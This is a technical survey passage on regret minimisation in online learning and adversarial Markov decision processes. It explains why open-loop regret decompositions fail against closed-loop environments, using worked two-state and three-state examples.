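Recent work has confirmed the full-information equality in other problems and found several cases where it fails. In *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that must label an item in each round when several labels may be acceptable. They prove that if the learner sees the whole set of acceptable labels after each round, and some rule in a known class is always right, minimax regret is the same whether or not the environment sees the learner's past draws. Their proof works backwards from the last round. At each stage, the past draws have affected only the loss already incurred, and the future loss depends only on the items and label sets announced so far.

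The equality between open-loop and closed-loop minimax regret fails when the learner sees only one acceptable label per round. In one example, the labels are the positive integers, and all but one are acceptable in each round. A learner that picks uniformly from 1 to T hits the bad label with probability at most 1/T, so its expected regret over T rounds against an open-loop environment is at most 1. But since the learner never sees the full sets of acceptable labels, a closed-loop environment can wait until the end to choose them. It can then make the label the learner drew in each round the bad one, unless it had revealed that label as acceptable, so regret grows in proportion to T. This advantage is closer to seeing the learner's current action than to remembering its past ones.

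Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, find a smaller gap with a similar origin. Their learner guesses one of k labels and is told only whether the guess was right. The paper counts expected mistakes, not regret, and assumes that one of a set of experts errs at most r times. With full information, adaptive and oblivious adversaries are equivalent. With right-or-wrong feedback and k experts who each always predict a different label, an oblivious adversary can force only on the order of k + r mistakes, while an adaptive one can force at least (k − 1)r/2.

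Against the oblivious adversary, the learner guesses at random for 16(k + r) rounds and notes which label appeared most often among its correct guesses. It then repeats that label, and starts again if it makes more than r mistakes. This strategy makes at most 34(k + r) mistakes on average. With k = r = 1,000, that is at most 68,000 mistakes, compared with at least 499,500 against the adaptive adversary.

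The adaptive adversary draws the right labels at random and decides when to stop the game. It gains because the promise about the best expert applies only to the feedback it has given. "Wrong" rules out the learner's guess but leaves the other labels open, so the adversary can later count an expert as having been right. In the standard bandit problem, the adversary cannot do this because it must choose a complete cost function before the learner draws an action, so the result does not conflict with the bound for Exp3.P. Filmus and colleagues show that the gap never exceeds a factor of order k log k. Their example uses a set of permitted label sequences, but they leave open whether an ordinary class of labelling rules can produce a gap of order k.

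When the learner must be private, an environment can gain by responding even with full information and no state. Differential privacy limits how much a change in one round's data can alter the probabilities of the learner's outputs, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) cites an earlier result that, when ε is 1/√T, some private learner has sublinear regret against oblivious adversaries, but an adaptive adversary can force any private learner into regret proportional to T. The paper extends this separation between oblivious and adaptive adversaries to comparators that may change action during the game.

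This is consistent with the five steps. It implies that any private learner with low regret on fixed sequences must use probabilities that depend on its own earlier draws. The averaged learner with fresh draws would still have low regret, but it would break the privacy limit.

Some apparent gaps may only reflect the methods of proof. In *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2024) study computationally efficient learners that receive items drawn at random from an unknown distribution, with labels set by an adversary. For simple classes of prediction rules, they obtain regret of about T^(3/4) against adaptive adversaries and √T against oblivious ones, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Both are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might remove the difference. For Lipschitz functions, whose values cannot change faster than a fixed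 rate, they already achieve the optimal regret rate against adaptive adversaries.

### A ranking based on cost ratios

Earlier research on online algorithms had ranked adversaries by a different measure. In 1994 Ben-David, Borodin, Karp, Tardos and Wigderson compared three of them by the ratio of the algorithm's cost to the adversary's own cost on the same requests. The oblivious adversary fixes all requests in advance, and its cost is the lowest possible for them in hindsight. The adaptive online adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier moves, but must serve it immediately. The adaptive offline adversary chooses requests the same way, but serves them optimally after the last one.

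Randomising does not help against the adaptive offline adversary, because if a randomised algorithm guarantees a competitive ratio c against it, some deterministic algorithm does too. If an algorithm has ratio c against the adaptive online adversary, and some algorithm achieves ratio d against the oblivious adversary, then the first algorithm has ratio at most c × d against the adaptive offline adversary.

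These ratios can differ greatly in problems where the corresponding regret does not, partly because the adversary's solution may change from round to round, whereas regret uses a fixed comparator. State also matters, as in paging, where fast memory holds k pages and each request for a page outside it counts as a fault. Randomised algorithms achieve a ratio of about ln k against the oblivious adversary. With k + 1 pages in all, an adaptive adversary can always request the one page that is missing. The algorithm then faults in every round, while the best solution in hindsight faults about once in k rounds, so the ratio is k. The adversary needs to know only what the fast memory currently holds, which is the state of the system.

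## How regret splits into simpler parts when costs are fixed in advance

When the system has a state, an action affects later rounds as well as its own, so the guarantees of stateless learning algorithms no longer apply directly. If the environment is open-loop, the learner's regret can be split into the regrets of stateless problems, one for each state, plus an error that stays small if the learner changes its policy slowly. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) introduced this split, and Guan and colleagues later based a general recipe for designing algorithms on it.

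In round t, the learner needs only to compute a policy P_t from the earlier cost functions f_1, …, f_{t−1} and draw its action from P_t(· | X_t). Guan and colleagues show that also using past states and actions would not lower the minimax regret. Because the environment fixes its cost functions in advance, the policies P_1, …, P_T are the same in every run.

Let P* be any comparator policy. The learner's regret against it is

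R(P*) = Σ_t ( E[f_t(X_t, U_t)] − η(P*, f_t) ),

where η(P*, f_t) is again the steady-state cost. A bound that holds for every P* also holds for the best one.

A small system with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", will serve as a check along the way. Each action does what its name suggests with probability 0.9 and the opposite with probability 0.1. The learner can influence the next state, unlike in the earlier two-state example.

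### Step 1: the expected cost is a product

Let μ_t(x) be the probability that the system is in state x in round t. Then

E[f_t(X_t, U_t)] = Σ_{x,u} μ_t(x) P_t(u | x) f_t(x, u).

The product μ_t(x) P_t(u | x) is the probability of the state-action pair (x, u), and f_t(x, u) is its cost. Multiplying the two to get the pair's contribution to the expected cost requires f_t(x, u) to be the same number whichever state the system reaches. Yu and colleagues state this condition as an equation: for any quantity Z that depends on the states and actions so far, the expected value of f_t(x, u) Z must equal f_t(x, u) times the expected value of Z. An open-loop environment satisfies the condition, but the argument breaks down for closed-loop environments, which respond to the system and generally do not satisfy it.

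Step 1 uses nothing else. It does not require mixing, and the learner need not know the transition probabilities.

### Step 2: the steady state replaces the actual distribution

The distribution μ_t depends on every policy the learner has used so far, which makes it awkward to work with. So the proof replaces it with π_t, the steady state of the current policy P_t. The cost of round t then becomes η(P_t, f_t). Because costs lie between 0 and 1, the replacement changes it by at most ‖μ_t − π_t‖. Summed over all rounds,

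R(P*) ≤ Σ_t [η(P_t, f_t) − η(P*, f_t)] + Σ_t ‖μ_t − π_t‖.

Mixing alone does not keep the error small. Suppose that in the two-state system the learner heads for B in odd rounds, by switching in A and staying in B, and heads for A in even rounds. Let state A cost 1 in odd rounds and state B cost 1 in even rounds, with all other costs 0. Whichever state the learner heads for, the system is there in the next round with probability 0.9, so the steady-state cost of the policy in use is always 0.1. But the state in each round depends on the previous round's policy, which headed for the other state. From round 2 on, the learner's actual expected cost is therefore 0.9 per round, and the error is proportional to T, even though the effect of the starting state fades quickly.

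The learner therefore has to change its policy slowly. Suppose that from one round to the next its action probabilities in any state change by at most ε in total. Three facts then limit the error:

- One round under P_{t−1} and one round under P_t, from the same starting distribution, give results that differ by at most ε.
- The two policies' steady states differ by at most (τ + 1)ε, where τ is the mixing constant. A small change of policy can shift the steady state by much more than ε, because its effects add up until the system forgets them.
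- Each round brings the actual distribution closer to the steady state by the factor e^(−1/τ), while the steady state itself moves by up to (τ + 1)ε. Apart from a starting error that fades, their distance never exceeds (τ + 1)²ε.

For the algorithm in step 4, ε is √(ln N / 2T), where N is the number of actions. The total error over T rounds is then at most (τ + 1)² √(T ln N / 2) + 2τ + 2, the bound that Guan and colleagues obtain.

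Even-Dar and colleagues motivate their model with paging, but their theorem does not apply to paging, which fails the mixing condition for the same reason as the patrol car. Under the stationary policy of never swapping a page, the starting state matters forever. As a partial remedy for systems that mix slowly, they suggest competing only with the policies that mix within some chosen time.

### Step 3: the steady-state gap becomes a sum over states

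What remains is the gap η(P_t, f_t) − η(P*, f_t). To split it by state, the proof needs a measure of what an action costs that includes its consequences. This is the relative value Q. For a policy P and cost function f,

Q(x, u) = Σ_{i≥1} ( E[f(X_i, U_i)] − η(P, f) ),

where the system starts in state x, the learner first takes action u, and it follows P from then on. So Q(x, u) is the total extra cost, compared with the long-run average, of starting that way. Mixing makes the sum finite, and it lies between −3τ and 3τ. Write Q(x, P) for the average of Q(x, u) when P chooses the action u. Separating the first round from the rest gives

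Q(x, u) = f(x, u) − η(P, f) + Σ_y K(y | x, u) Q(y, P).

The comparison lemma states that for any two policies P and P*,

η(P, f) − η(P*, f) = Σ_x π_{P*}(x) [Q(x, P) − Q(x, P*)].

To prove the lemma, we average both sides of the equation for Q over states drawn from the steady state of P* and actions drawn from P*. The left side becomes the average of Q(x, P*). On the right, the costs average to η(P*, f), and the last term becomes the average of Q(y, P), where y is the state one move later. This equals the average of Q(x, P), because a move under P* leaves its steady state unchanged. Rearranging gives the lemma.

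Even-Dar and colleagues prove this equality, which they describe as a variant of an earlier result by Kakade. Guan and colleagues prove a looser version that gives an upper bound on the gap. It holds for any function that satisfies the equation for Q with "at most" in place of "equals", so it allows functions that are easier to compute than the exact Q.

The two-state system shows the lemma at work. Let state A cost 1 and state B cost 0, whatever the action. The learner always switches, so it spends half its time in each state and its steady-state cost is 0.5. The comparator heads for B, is there 90 per cent of the time, and has a steady-state cost of 0.1. The gap is 0.4. The relative values for the learner's policy are:

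| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| State B | −0.722 | −0.278 |

In A both policies switch, so the difference is 0. In B the learner switches and the comparator stays, and the learner's choice is worse by −0.278 + 0.722 = 0.444. B has weight 0.9 in the comparator's steady state, and 0.9 × 0.444 ≈ 0.4, which matches the lemma.

We can also calculate the 0.444 directly. Staying in B once, where the learner would have switched, lowers the chance of being in A next round by 0.8. The learner switches in every round after that, so the difference changes sign and shrinks to 0.8 of its size each round. The total saving is 0.8 − 0.64 + 0.512 − …, which is 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.444.

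Both actions cost 0 in state B, so a learning algorithm that used only f could not distinguish them there. They differ only in Q. The weights must come from the comparator's steady state, because using the learner's would give B a weight of 0.5 and incorrectly make the sum 0.222.

### Step 4: every state gets its own learning algorithm

Write Q_t for the relative value under the learner's policy P_t and the cost function f_t. Adding up the lemma over all rounds gives

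Σ_t [η(P_t, f_t) − η(P*, f_t)] = Σ_x π_{P*}(x) Σ_t [Q_t(x, P_t) − Q_t(x, P*)].

The weights π_{P*}(x) factor out of the sum over rounds because the comparator never changes its policy. For each state x, the inner sum is then the regret of a stateless learner that chooses among N actions with costs Q_t(x, ·). If each of these regrets is at most B, so is their weighted average. The learner does not need to know the weights, and the bound does not depend on the number of states.

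So the learner runs a separate copy of exponential weights in every state. In each round it

1. acts according to the copy that belongs to the current state;
2. sees the whole cost function f_t;
3. computes Q_t for all states and actions, which means solving one system of linear equations;
4. updates every copy, including those for states where the system is not.

Step 4 of the proof therefore needs full information, and it needs the transition probabilities, without which the learner could not compute Q_t.

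The costs Q_t(x, ·) depend on P_t, which the copies have just chosen, but not on the action that the learner then draws. Each copy therefore receives costs that depend on its own probabilities and on those of the copies in other states, although the environment in the real problem is open-loop. The guarantee of exponential weights still applies because, as the previous section explained, it holds for every sequence of cost functions, however the sequence was generated.

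### What the bound amounts to

Putting the steps together, Guan and colleagues get a regret of at most

6τ √(2T ln N) + (τ + 1)² √(T ln N / 2) + 2τ + 2.

The 6τ term comes from the separate learners, and the rest is the error from step 2. For the two-state system, τ is about 4.5. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is about 4,950, which is not much use because it is about half the largest possible cost. Over a million rounds it is about 49,400, or about 5 per cent of the largest possible cost.

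Even-Dar and colleagues proposed this algorithm under the name MDP-E. Guan and colleagues derive it from their general recipe, which starts from a backward recursion for the minimax regret. In Even-Dar and colleagues' analysis, the regret of the separate learners is only √(3τT ln N), because they assume a learning algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the range of its costs. That assumption cannot hold in general, because multiplying every cost by ten multiplies the regret by ten. Regret must therefore grow in proportion to the range, as it does in the bound above. Correcting this does not change the order of their result, since the error from step 2 contributes a larger term, in τ².

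No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, because even in a problem with a single state the worst-case regret is at least of order √(T ln N).

The more obvious method of treating every deterministic policy as one option in a single stateless problem is impractical because there are too many policies. A shop with 100 stock levels and 10 possible order sizes has 10^100 of them. Even if a computer could handle them all, the regret bound would grow with the square root of the number of states, while the bound for MDP-E does not depend on that number.

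### Changing the policy less often

MDP-E solves a system of equations in every round. Yu and colleagues avoid most of this computation by dividing time into phases and keeping one policy in each phase. Their algorithm, a version of follow-the-perturbed-leader, starts each phase by computing the best stationary policy for the average of all cost functions so far. The random noise it adds keeps consecutive policies similar. Phase m lasts about m^(1/3) rounds, so phases are only about 34 rounds long after a million rounds.

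Their proof uses steps 1 and 2 but not the comparison lemma. The policy is fixed within each phase, so the system settles and the error from step 2 totals at most a constant over the phase. The rest of the proof uses a hypothetical learner that adopts each policy one phase early, so its policy in each phase already accounts for that phase's costs. This learner does as well as the best fixed policy, apart from the effect of the noise. The real learner does not do much worse, because consecutive policies are similar. The total regret is about T^(3/4).

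Guan and colleagues get a better result by applying their own recipe to phases. Suppose there are M phases of equal length. Longer phases make the separate learners slower to react, which adds regret proportional to T/√M. Each new phase also adds a constant from step 2, for a total proportional to M. The two terms balance when M is T^(2/3), so each phase lasts T^(1/3) rounds and the regret is of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means 10,000 phases of 100 rounds.

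Guan and colleagues improve on the bound of Yu and colleagues through their choice of phase lengths. With the slowly growing phases that Yu and colleagues use, the bound of Guan and colleagues is also about T^(3/4). The better phase lengths require knowing T in advance, but restarting with a doubled guess whenever the number of rounds reaches the current guess should remove that requirement while increasing the bound by a constant factor.

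Updating less often raises the regret bound. In the two-state system over a million rounds, the bound is about 417,000 with 10,000 phases and about 49,400 with updates in every round. These are upper bounds, so the real difference in regret may be smaller.

### Linear optimisation over state-action distributions

Steps 3 and 4 have an alternative. Instead of a policy, let the learner choose the steady-state distribution of state-action pairs, ν(x, u) = π_P(x) P(u | x). The steady-state cost is then Σ ν(x, u) f_t(x, u), which is linear in ν. The possible distributions are those for which one move leaves the share of every state unchanged:

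Σ_{x,u} K(y | x, u) ν(x, u) = Σ_u ν(y, u) for every state y.

These constraints are linear, so the possible choices form a polytope, a region with flat sides. The learner faces one stateless problem, in which it picks a point in this region each round and incurs a linear cost. To act, it converts the point back into a policy by dividing each ν(x, u) by the total for state x. Steps 1 and 2 do not change.

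Guan and colleagues solve this problem with a method that keeps the chosen point away from the edge of the region, and they compare the learner only with policies that also stay away from the edge. This restriction is awkward because every deterministic policy lies on the edge, and one of them is always among the best in hindsight. Their bound also contains the term (τ + 1)²TΔ, where Δ is the largest change of policy in any round, so it guarantees low regret only if Δ is small.

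Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu avoid both problems in *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019). They also shrink the region, but by an amount that vanishes quickly as T grows, so their comparison covers all stationary policies. The learner's regret is of order √(τT(ln S + ln N)), up to a further factor of ln T, where S is the number of states. It grows with τ as √τ, whereas MDP-E's regret grows as τ². One reason is that the learner here controls the steady state directly and can make it move slowly, which removes one of the two factors of τ + 1 in step 2.

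The paper's description of the problem lets the adversary react to the states, including the current one, but the theorem does not cover this case. It is stated for an arbitrary sequence of rewards, and its proof needs step 1. In the earlier example where no action mattered, an environment that reacted to the current state caused every learner to have regret of about T/2.

The paper also covers systems with too many states to list. For these, the learner considers only distributions it can build from a small number d of given ones, and its computing time per round depends on d instead of S. Regret is still of order √T up to logarithms, but only compared with policies that the same d distributions can represent.

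| Algorithm | When the policy changes | Regret in T and τ |
|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and colleagues | Every round | τ²√T |
| Rivera Cardoso and colleagues | Every round | √(τT), times ln T |
| Guan and colleagues, with phases | Every T^(1/3) rounds | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and colleagues | At the start of slowly growing phases | about T^(3/4) |

### Seeing less and knowing less

All the rates in the table assume full information. In *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, Neu and György gave the first rigorous rate for bandit feedback in a mixing system with known transitions. The rate is T^(2/3) times a small logarithmic factor.

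Most later work divides play into episodes. The policy then determines the exact distribution of the state at each point of an episode. That distribution doesn't have to converge, so the proof no longer needs step 2 or the mixing condition. In 2013, Zimin and Neu used the linear approach to find the optimal rate for known transitions. Under bandit feedback, this rate is √(HSNT) up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of rounds in an episode and T is the number of episodes.

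Unknown transitions make the problem harder because the learner must also find out where its actions lead. No learner can then guarantee regret below the order of H√(SNT), even if it sees every cost function in full. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, reached HS√(NT) with full information, and Jin and colleagues (2020) matched this under bandit feedback. Two papers removed the remaining √S factor in November 2026. Li and Tsuchiya, in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, reach the optimal order with high probability, and Zhang, in *B²OMD*, reaches it on average.

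The extra √S came from how earlier proofs handled errors in the estimated transitions. They kept a set of plausible transition probabilities and bounded the effect of the errors by the size of that set. Li and Tsuchiya instead estimate how much cost the error causes and add this estimate to the costs that the learning algorithm uses. They also feed in each observed cost gradually over later episodes, which avoids dividing it by a visiting probability that the learner does not know. Zhang also adds a correction to the costs, and estimates it by holding each policy fixed for a block of episodes.

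The sizes are easier to compare with numbers. For H = 10, S = 100 and N = 4, the optimal regret is the following multiple of √T, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| | Learner sees the whole cost function | Learner sees only its own costs |
|---|---|---|
| Known transitions | 10 | 63 |
| Unknown transitions | 200 | 200 |

Once the transitions are unknown, seeing the other costs no longer helps. With the 2020 bound, the bottom row would be 2,000. But the new results are about very long horizons. Li and Tsuchiya's bound has a second term that hardly depends on T and is at least 6 × 10^11 for these numbers, so the bound is lower than the largest possible total cost only after some 60 billion episodes. Both papers still assume, as step 1 does, that the environment is open-loop.

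If the transitions may change, low regret is impossible in general. In *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) still obtain regret of order √T against a chosen class of policies if all the transitions satisfy a uniform mixing condition. Their algorithm must track every policy in the class, so it is practical only for small classes, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists in general. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Jin (2023) obtains regret of order √T plus a measure of how adversarial the transitions are, which is 0 for fixed transitions and can be as large as order T.

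## Why the split fails when costs depend on the learner's state

Most of the open-loop proof still works against a closed-loop environment. A learner such as MDP-E computes its policy P_t from the earlier cost functions f_1, …, f_{t−1}, however those functions were chosen. But the cost functions now depend on the states the system reached, so both they and the policies differ from run to run. A step of the proof still works if it holds within every run, whatever cost functions that run produced.

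### The steps that still hold

The comparison lemma (step 3) passes this test. Its proof is algebra about steady states for one cost function at a time, so it does not matter how the environment chose that function.

Step 4 passes as well, because the guarantee of exponential weights holds for every sequence of costs. So in every run, and for every comparator P*, MDP-E satisfies

Σ_t [η(P_t, f_t) − η(P*, f_t)] ≤ 6τ√(2T ln N).

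P* can even be the policy that turns out best in that particular run.

Part of step 2 still holds. In every run, the learner's action probabilities change by at most ε from one round to the next, so the steady state π_t of its current policy moves slowly. But step 2 also requires the actual distribution of the state to follow π_t and to determine the expected cost, and the second of these requirements depends on step 1.

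### Where step 1 goes wrong

The product formula in step 1 comes from a sum whose terms are f_t(x, u) times an indicator that is 1 if the pair (x, u) occurs and 0 otherwise. In an open-loop environment, f_t(x, u) is a constant, so the average of each term is that constant times the probability that the pair occurs. In a closed-loop environment, f_t(x, u) and the indicator are both random and can be correlated, in which case the average of their product is not the product of their averages.

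The earlier two-state example shows the size of the error. The system stays in its current state with probability 0.9, actions have no effect, and the current-state environment assigns a cost of 1 to the occupied state and 0 to the other. After many rounds, the system is in A half the time, and A costs 1 half the time. Step 1 would multiply these frequencies to get 0.5 × 0.5 for A and the same for B, a total of 0.5 per round. But each state costs 1 exactly when the system is in it, so the learner's actual cost is 1 in every round.

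*Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017) explains that the open-loop assumption makes it possible to compute expected costs under any sequence of state distributions, and so to relate the steady-state regret to the learner's actual regret.

In a problem without states, drawing each action with fresh randomness protects a learner that sees every cost. It does not help when costs depend on the learner's state X_t, because X_t results from earlier draws, which the environment may have seen, and the learner cannot redraw it.

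### The corrected identity

The product formula is correct if it uses the state distribution conditioned on the announced cost functions. Let ν_t(x) be the probability that the system is in state x in round t, given f_1, …, f_t. Let c_t(x) = Σ_u P_t(u | x) f_t(x, u) be the learner's average cost in state x. The environment does not see the current action, so the learner's action in state x still has probabilities P_t(u | x) after f_t is announced. The learner's expected cost in round t, given the announcements, is therefore Σ_x ν_t(x) c_t(x).

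Under the steady state, the cost would be η(P_t, f_t) = Σ_x π_t(x) c_t(x). Adding and subtracting this term, and averaging over runs, gives

E[Σ_t f_t(X_t, U_t) − Σ_t η(P*, f_t)] = E[Σ_t (η(P_t, f_t) − η(P*, f_t))] + E[Σ_t Σ_x (ν_t(x) − π_t(x)) c_t(x)].

The left side is the external regret against P*. The first term on the right is the steady-state part, which steps 3 and 4 keep small in every run. The second term adds up the gaps between the conditional distribution of the state and the steady state, weighted by cost. (If the learner also used its past states and actions to choose P_t, then ν_t would have to be conditional on P_t as well.)

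If the environment is open-loop, the announcements give no information about the state, so ν_t is the distribution μ_t from the earlier proof, and the identity reduces to the old split. In a closed-loop environment, the announcements can reveal a great deal about the state.

### Why mixing does not close the gap

Between rounds, the system's transition moves the conditional distribution closer to the steady state π_t, shrinking the distance by at least the factor e^(−1/τ). The environment then announces the next cost function, which can move the distribution away again by revealing information about the state. In an open-loop environment, the announcement reveals nothing about the state, so only the movement towards π_t remains and mixing is enough.

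In the two-state example, suppose the current-state environment announces that A costs 1. The system is then certainly in A. After one move the odds are 0.9 to 0.1, slightly closer to the steady state of half and half, and the next announcement makes the state certain again. The past-only environment charges the system's previous state, so its announcement leaves the odds at 0.9 to 0.1. One move changes them to 0.82 to 0.18, and the next announcement restores 0.9 to 0.1.

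The gap in the identity is therefore 0.5 per round against the current-state environment and, after the first round, 0.4 per round against the past-only one. Every policy has the same steady-state cost in this example, so the steady-state part is 0 and the gaps account for all the regret calculated earlier, which over 100 rounds was 50 against the current-state environment and 40.1 against the past-only one.

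The average of ν_t over everything the environment might announce is μ_t, and mixing does take μ_t to equal probability on A and B. The deviations of ν_t towards A and towards B cancel in that average but not in the learner's cost, because each deviation comes with a cost function that puts the cost on the likelier state.

Mixing does help when the environment's information is out of date. If the environment learned the state ten rounds late, the gap in this example would be at most 0.5 × 0.8^10, or about 0.05 per round. The regret would still be proportional to T, but with a constant about a tenth as large.

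The path of the state also shows the loss. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) points out that if the environment fixes its cost functions in advance, the learner's state follows a Markov chain whose transition probabilities change over time. Mixing is a property of such chains. When the costs respond to the learner's state, the learner's later policies depend on earlier states through the costs, so the present state no longer contains everything relevant about the past. Given all the announcements of the current-state environment, the path is deterministic.

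### How the error gets into a proof

The mistake is easy to make without noticing. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues describe an adversary that sees the current state, but their theorem does not cover it. The proof fails for that adversary in a lemma about the difference between the steady-state reward and the learner's expected reward. The first line, which is step 1, multiplies the reward function by the state distribution obtained by applying the learner's policies one after another to the initial distribution.

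In the two-state example with a single action, the difference against the current-state environment is 50 after 100 rounds. If the lemma covered this environment, the difference would stay below 10 however long the game lasted.

Step 1 does not need a strictly open-loop environment, though. What breaks it is a cost function that depends on the outcome of a random draw. Suppose the environment responds to the learner's policies but never sees its states or actions, and the learner computes its policies from the announced cost functions alone. Neither side then reacts to any draw, so anyone who knew both rules could write down the whole list of cost functions beforehand, and the open-loop bound on external regret applies. In Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary*, the adversary's choice depends on the learner's past policies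 in this way. (Their main interest is policy regret, which the argument here does not bound.)

### A three-state system where every learner fails

The learner had no choice in the two-state example, which leaves open whether regret is linear only because the problem is degenerate. Yu and colleagues constructed a system with a middle, a left and a right state in which the learner does have a choice. In the middle state, the learner chooses to go left or right. It moves there with probability 1 − p and stays in the middle with a small probability p. From the left or right state, it always returns to the middle in the next round.

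Restated as costs, the opponent's rule is this:

- The middle state always costs 1.
- If the learner has just chosen to go left, the left state costs 1 and the right state costs 0.
- If the learner has just chosen to go right, the right state costs 1 and the left state costs 0.

The opponent uses only the previous round's action, so it is a past-only environment. The learner incurs a loss of 1 in every round under every policy, because it always arrives at the side it has just chosen, and the loss is 0 on the other side.

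Without states, only an environment that saw the current action could do this. Here the learner chooses a side in one round and incurs the cost in the next, so the opponent has time to react. Randomising does not help, because the opponent sets the cost after seeing the result of the random choice.

The learner's external regret follows from four facts:

1. The learner leaves the middle with probability 1 − p whichever way it goes, and then comes straight back. Its long-run share of rounds in the middle, m, satisfies m = pm + (1 − m), so m = 1/(2 − p). With p = 0.1, that is about 0.526.
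2. After each round in the middle, exactly one side is free. Over T rounds there are therefore about T/(2 − p) rounds with a free side.
3. The policy "always go left" has a steady state that puts (1 − p)/(2 − p), about 0.474, on the left state. It saves that much in each round in which the left state is free. "Always go right" saves the same amount whenever the right state is free.
4. The savings of the two policies therefore add up to T(1 − p)/(2 − p)², and the better policy has at least half of this.

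The learner saves nothing, so its external regret is at least

T(1 − p) / (2(2 − p)²),

apart from a constant below 1 for the start of the game. With p = 0.1 this is about 0.125T. It holds whether the comparator is the best policy of each run or the best on average over runs, because the better of two policies has at least half their combined savings either way.

The rule does not fully specify the costs of the left and right states in the round after the learner visits either one, when the learner is certain to be in the middle. The calculation assumes that both then cost 1, which gives the lowest regret. If the opponent instead made one of them free in those rounds too, depending on the learner's previous action, the bound would rise to T(1 − p)/(2(2 − p)), about 0.237T.

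Yu and colleagues instead state that one of the two policies earns a total reward of at least 1/2 − p over all T rounds. That total does not grow with T, so the bound would allow the average regret to go to zero. Multiplying the bound by T would make it false, because it would then be 0.4T at p = 0.1, while a learner that flips a fair coin in every round has regret of only 0.125T, or 0.237T if there is always a free side. Their conclusion that average regret stays bounded away from zero is still correct.

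The system satisfies even the strong mixing condition of Guan and colleagues. It can reach the middle state from any state in one step, and each round shrinks the difference between two starting distributions by at least a fraction p. With p = 0.1, τ is about 9.5, and MDP-E's regret against any open-loop environment is at most about 132√T + 21. Over 100 million rounds, this bound is about 1.3 million. Against the opponent described here, every learner, including MDP-E, has regret of at least 12.5 million.

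Regret still grows linearly when mixing is faster. With p = 0.5, each round halves the difference between two starting distributions, but regret is at least 0.111T.

### Where the regret sits

The identity shows why a better learning algorithm cannot help. Suppose p = 0.1 and the learner goes left with a fixed probability whenever it is in the middle. The table gives expected regret per 1,000 rounds against the better of the two constant policies, ignoring the start of the game.

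| Probability of going left | Steady-state part | Gap between conditional distribution and steady state | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 124.7 | 124.7 |
| 0.75 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 187.0 |
| 1 | 249.3 | 0 | 249.3 |

A learner that always goes left incurs a cost of 1 in every round, which equals its steady-state cost, so there is no gap between the two. But "always go right" has a much lower cost when evaluated on the announced cost functions, and all of the regret is in the steady-state part.

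A learner that flips a fair coin does as well in the steady-state calculation as either constant policy, so its regret comes entirely from the gap. Its steady state puts probability 0.237 on each side, so the formula counts it as being in the free state 23.7 per cent of the time. But the right state is announced as free only when the learner has just chosen to go left. The learner is then in the left state with probability 0.9, in the middle with probability 0.1, and never in the right state.

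Steps 3 and 4 guarantee that MDP-E makes the steady-state part small in every run. Its total regret is nonetheless linear, at least 0.125T, so almost all of it must be in the gap.

### No better policy was available

Under policy regret, the opponent responds to the comparator. If "always go right" had been playing, the opponent would have assigned cost 1 to the right state and 0 to the left, so the policy would have incurred cost 1 in every round. The same holds for any other policy, stationary or not, because the opponent always assigns cost 1 to the side the player has chosen. The learner and the comparator therefore both have total cost T, and policy regret is 0 for every learner.

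The external regret of 0.125T measures what "always go left" or "always go right" would have saved if the opponent had kept reacting to the learner while the comparator collected the free rounds. No player could have played under those conditions, so this regret does not mean that the learner missed a better policy. The two-state example is similar, since its policy regret is also 0 against all three environments.

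The counterexample proves that no learner can guarantee sublinear external regret against closed-loop environments, and Dinh and colleagues cite it for that purpose. They also call external regret inadequate when the adversary can adapt, and use policy regret instead. But the counterexample gives no reason to think that a closed-loop environment can make a learner do worse than some policy it could actually have followed. Showing that requires a different kind of environment, such as the loyalty rule, under which the learner's action in round 1 determines its later costs.

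### An earlier impossibility result

Mannor and Shimkin found before Yu and colleagues that low regret can be impossible to achieve in a system with states. Their 2001 paper, *Adaptive Strategies and Regret Minimization in Arbitrarily Varying Markov Environments*, studies stochastic games, in which the opponent's actions may affect the next state as well as the payoff. The fuller journal version, *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Competitive Markov Decision Processes*, followed in 2003.

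Their benchmark extends one from repeated games without states, where a learner can secure in the long run the payoff of the best response to the opponent's observed action frequencies. With states, the benchmark is the payoff of the learner's best response to the stationary opponent strategy that matches the observed frequencies of states and actions. No learner can reach this benchmark in general, and the two papers replace it with a weaker, reachable goal. Yu and colleagues summarise the finding as the nonexistence of no-regret strategies for the general model. They report similar conclusions for a simpler model, repeated games whose stages vary in length.

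In that general model, the learner observes the opponent's action only in the system's current state. Yu and colleagues attribute the regret in Mannor and Shimkin's counterexample to this limited observation. They call their own example stronger: the learner knows the transition probabilities and sees every cost function in full, and the opponent has no influence on the state.

The two results also use different comparators, so neither implies the other. Mannor and Shimkin's benchmark uses the opponent's observed behaviour in each state. In the three-state system, whenever the learner is in the left or right state, the opponent puts the cost on that state. Every policy incurs a cost of 1 per round against an opponent that always behaves this way. A learner that has visited both sides therefore has no regret by this benchmark, although its external regret is at least 0.125T.

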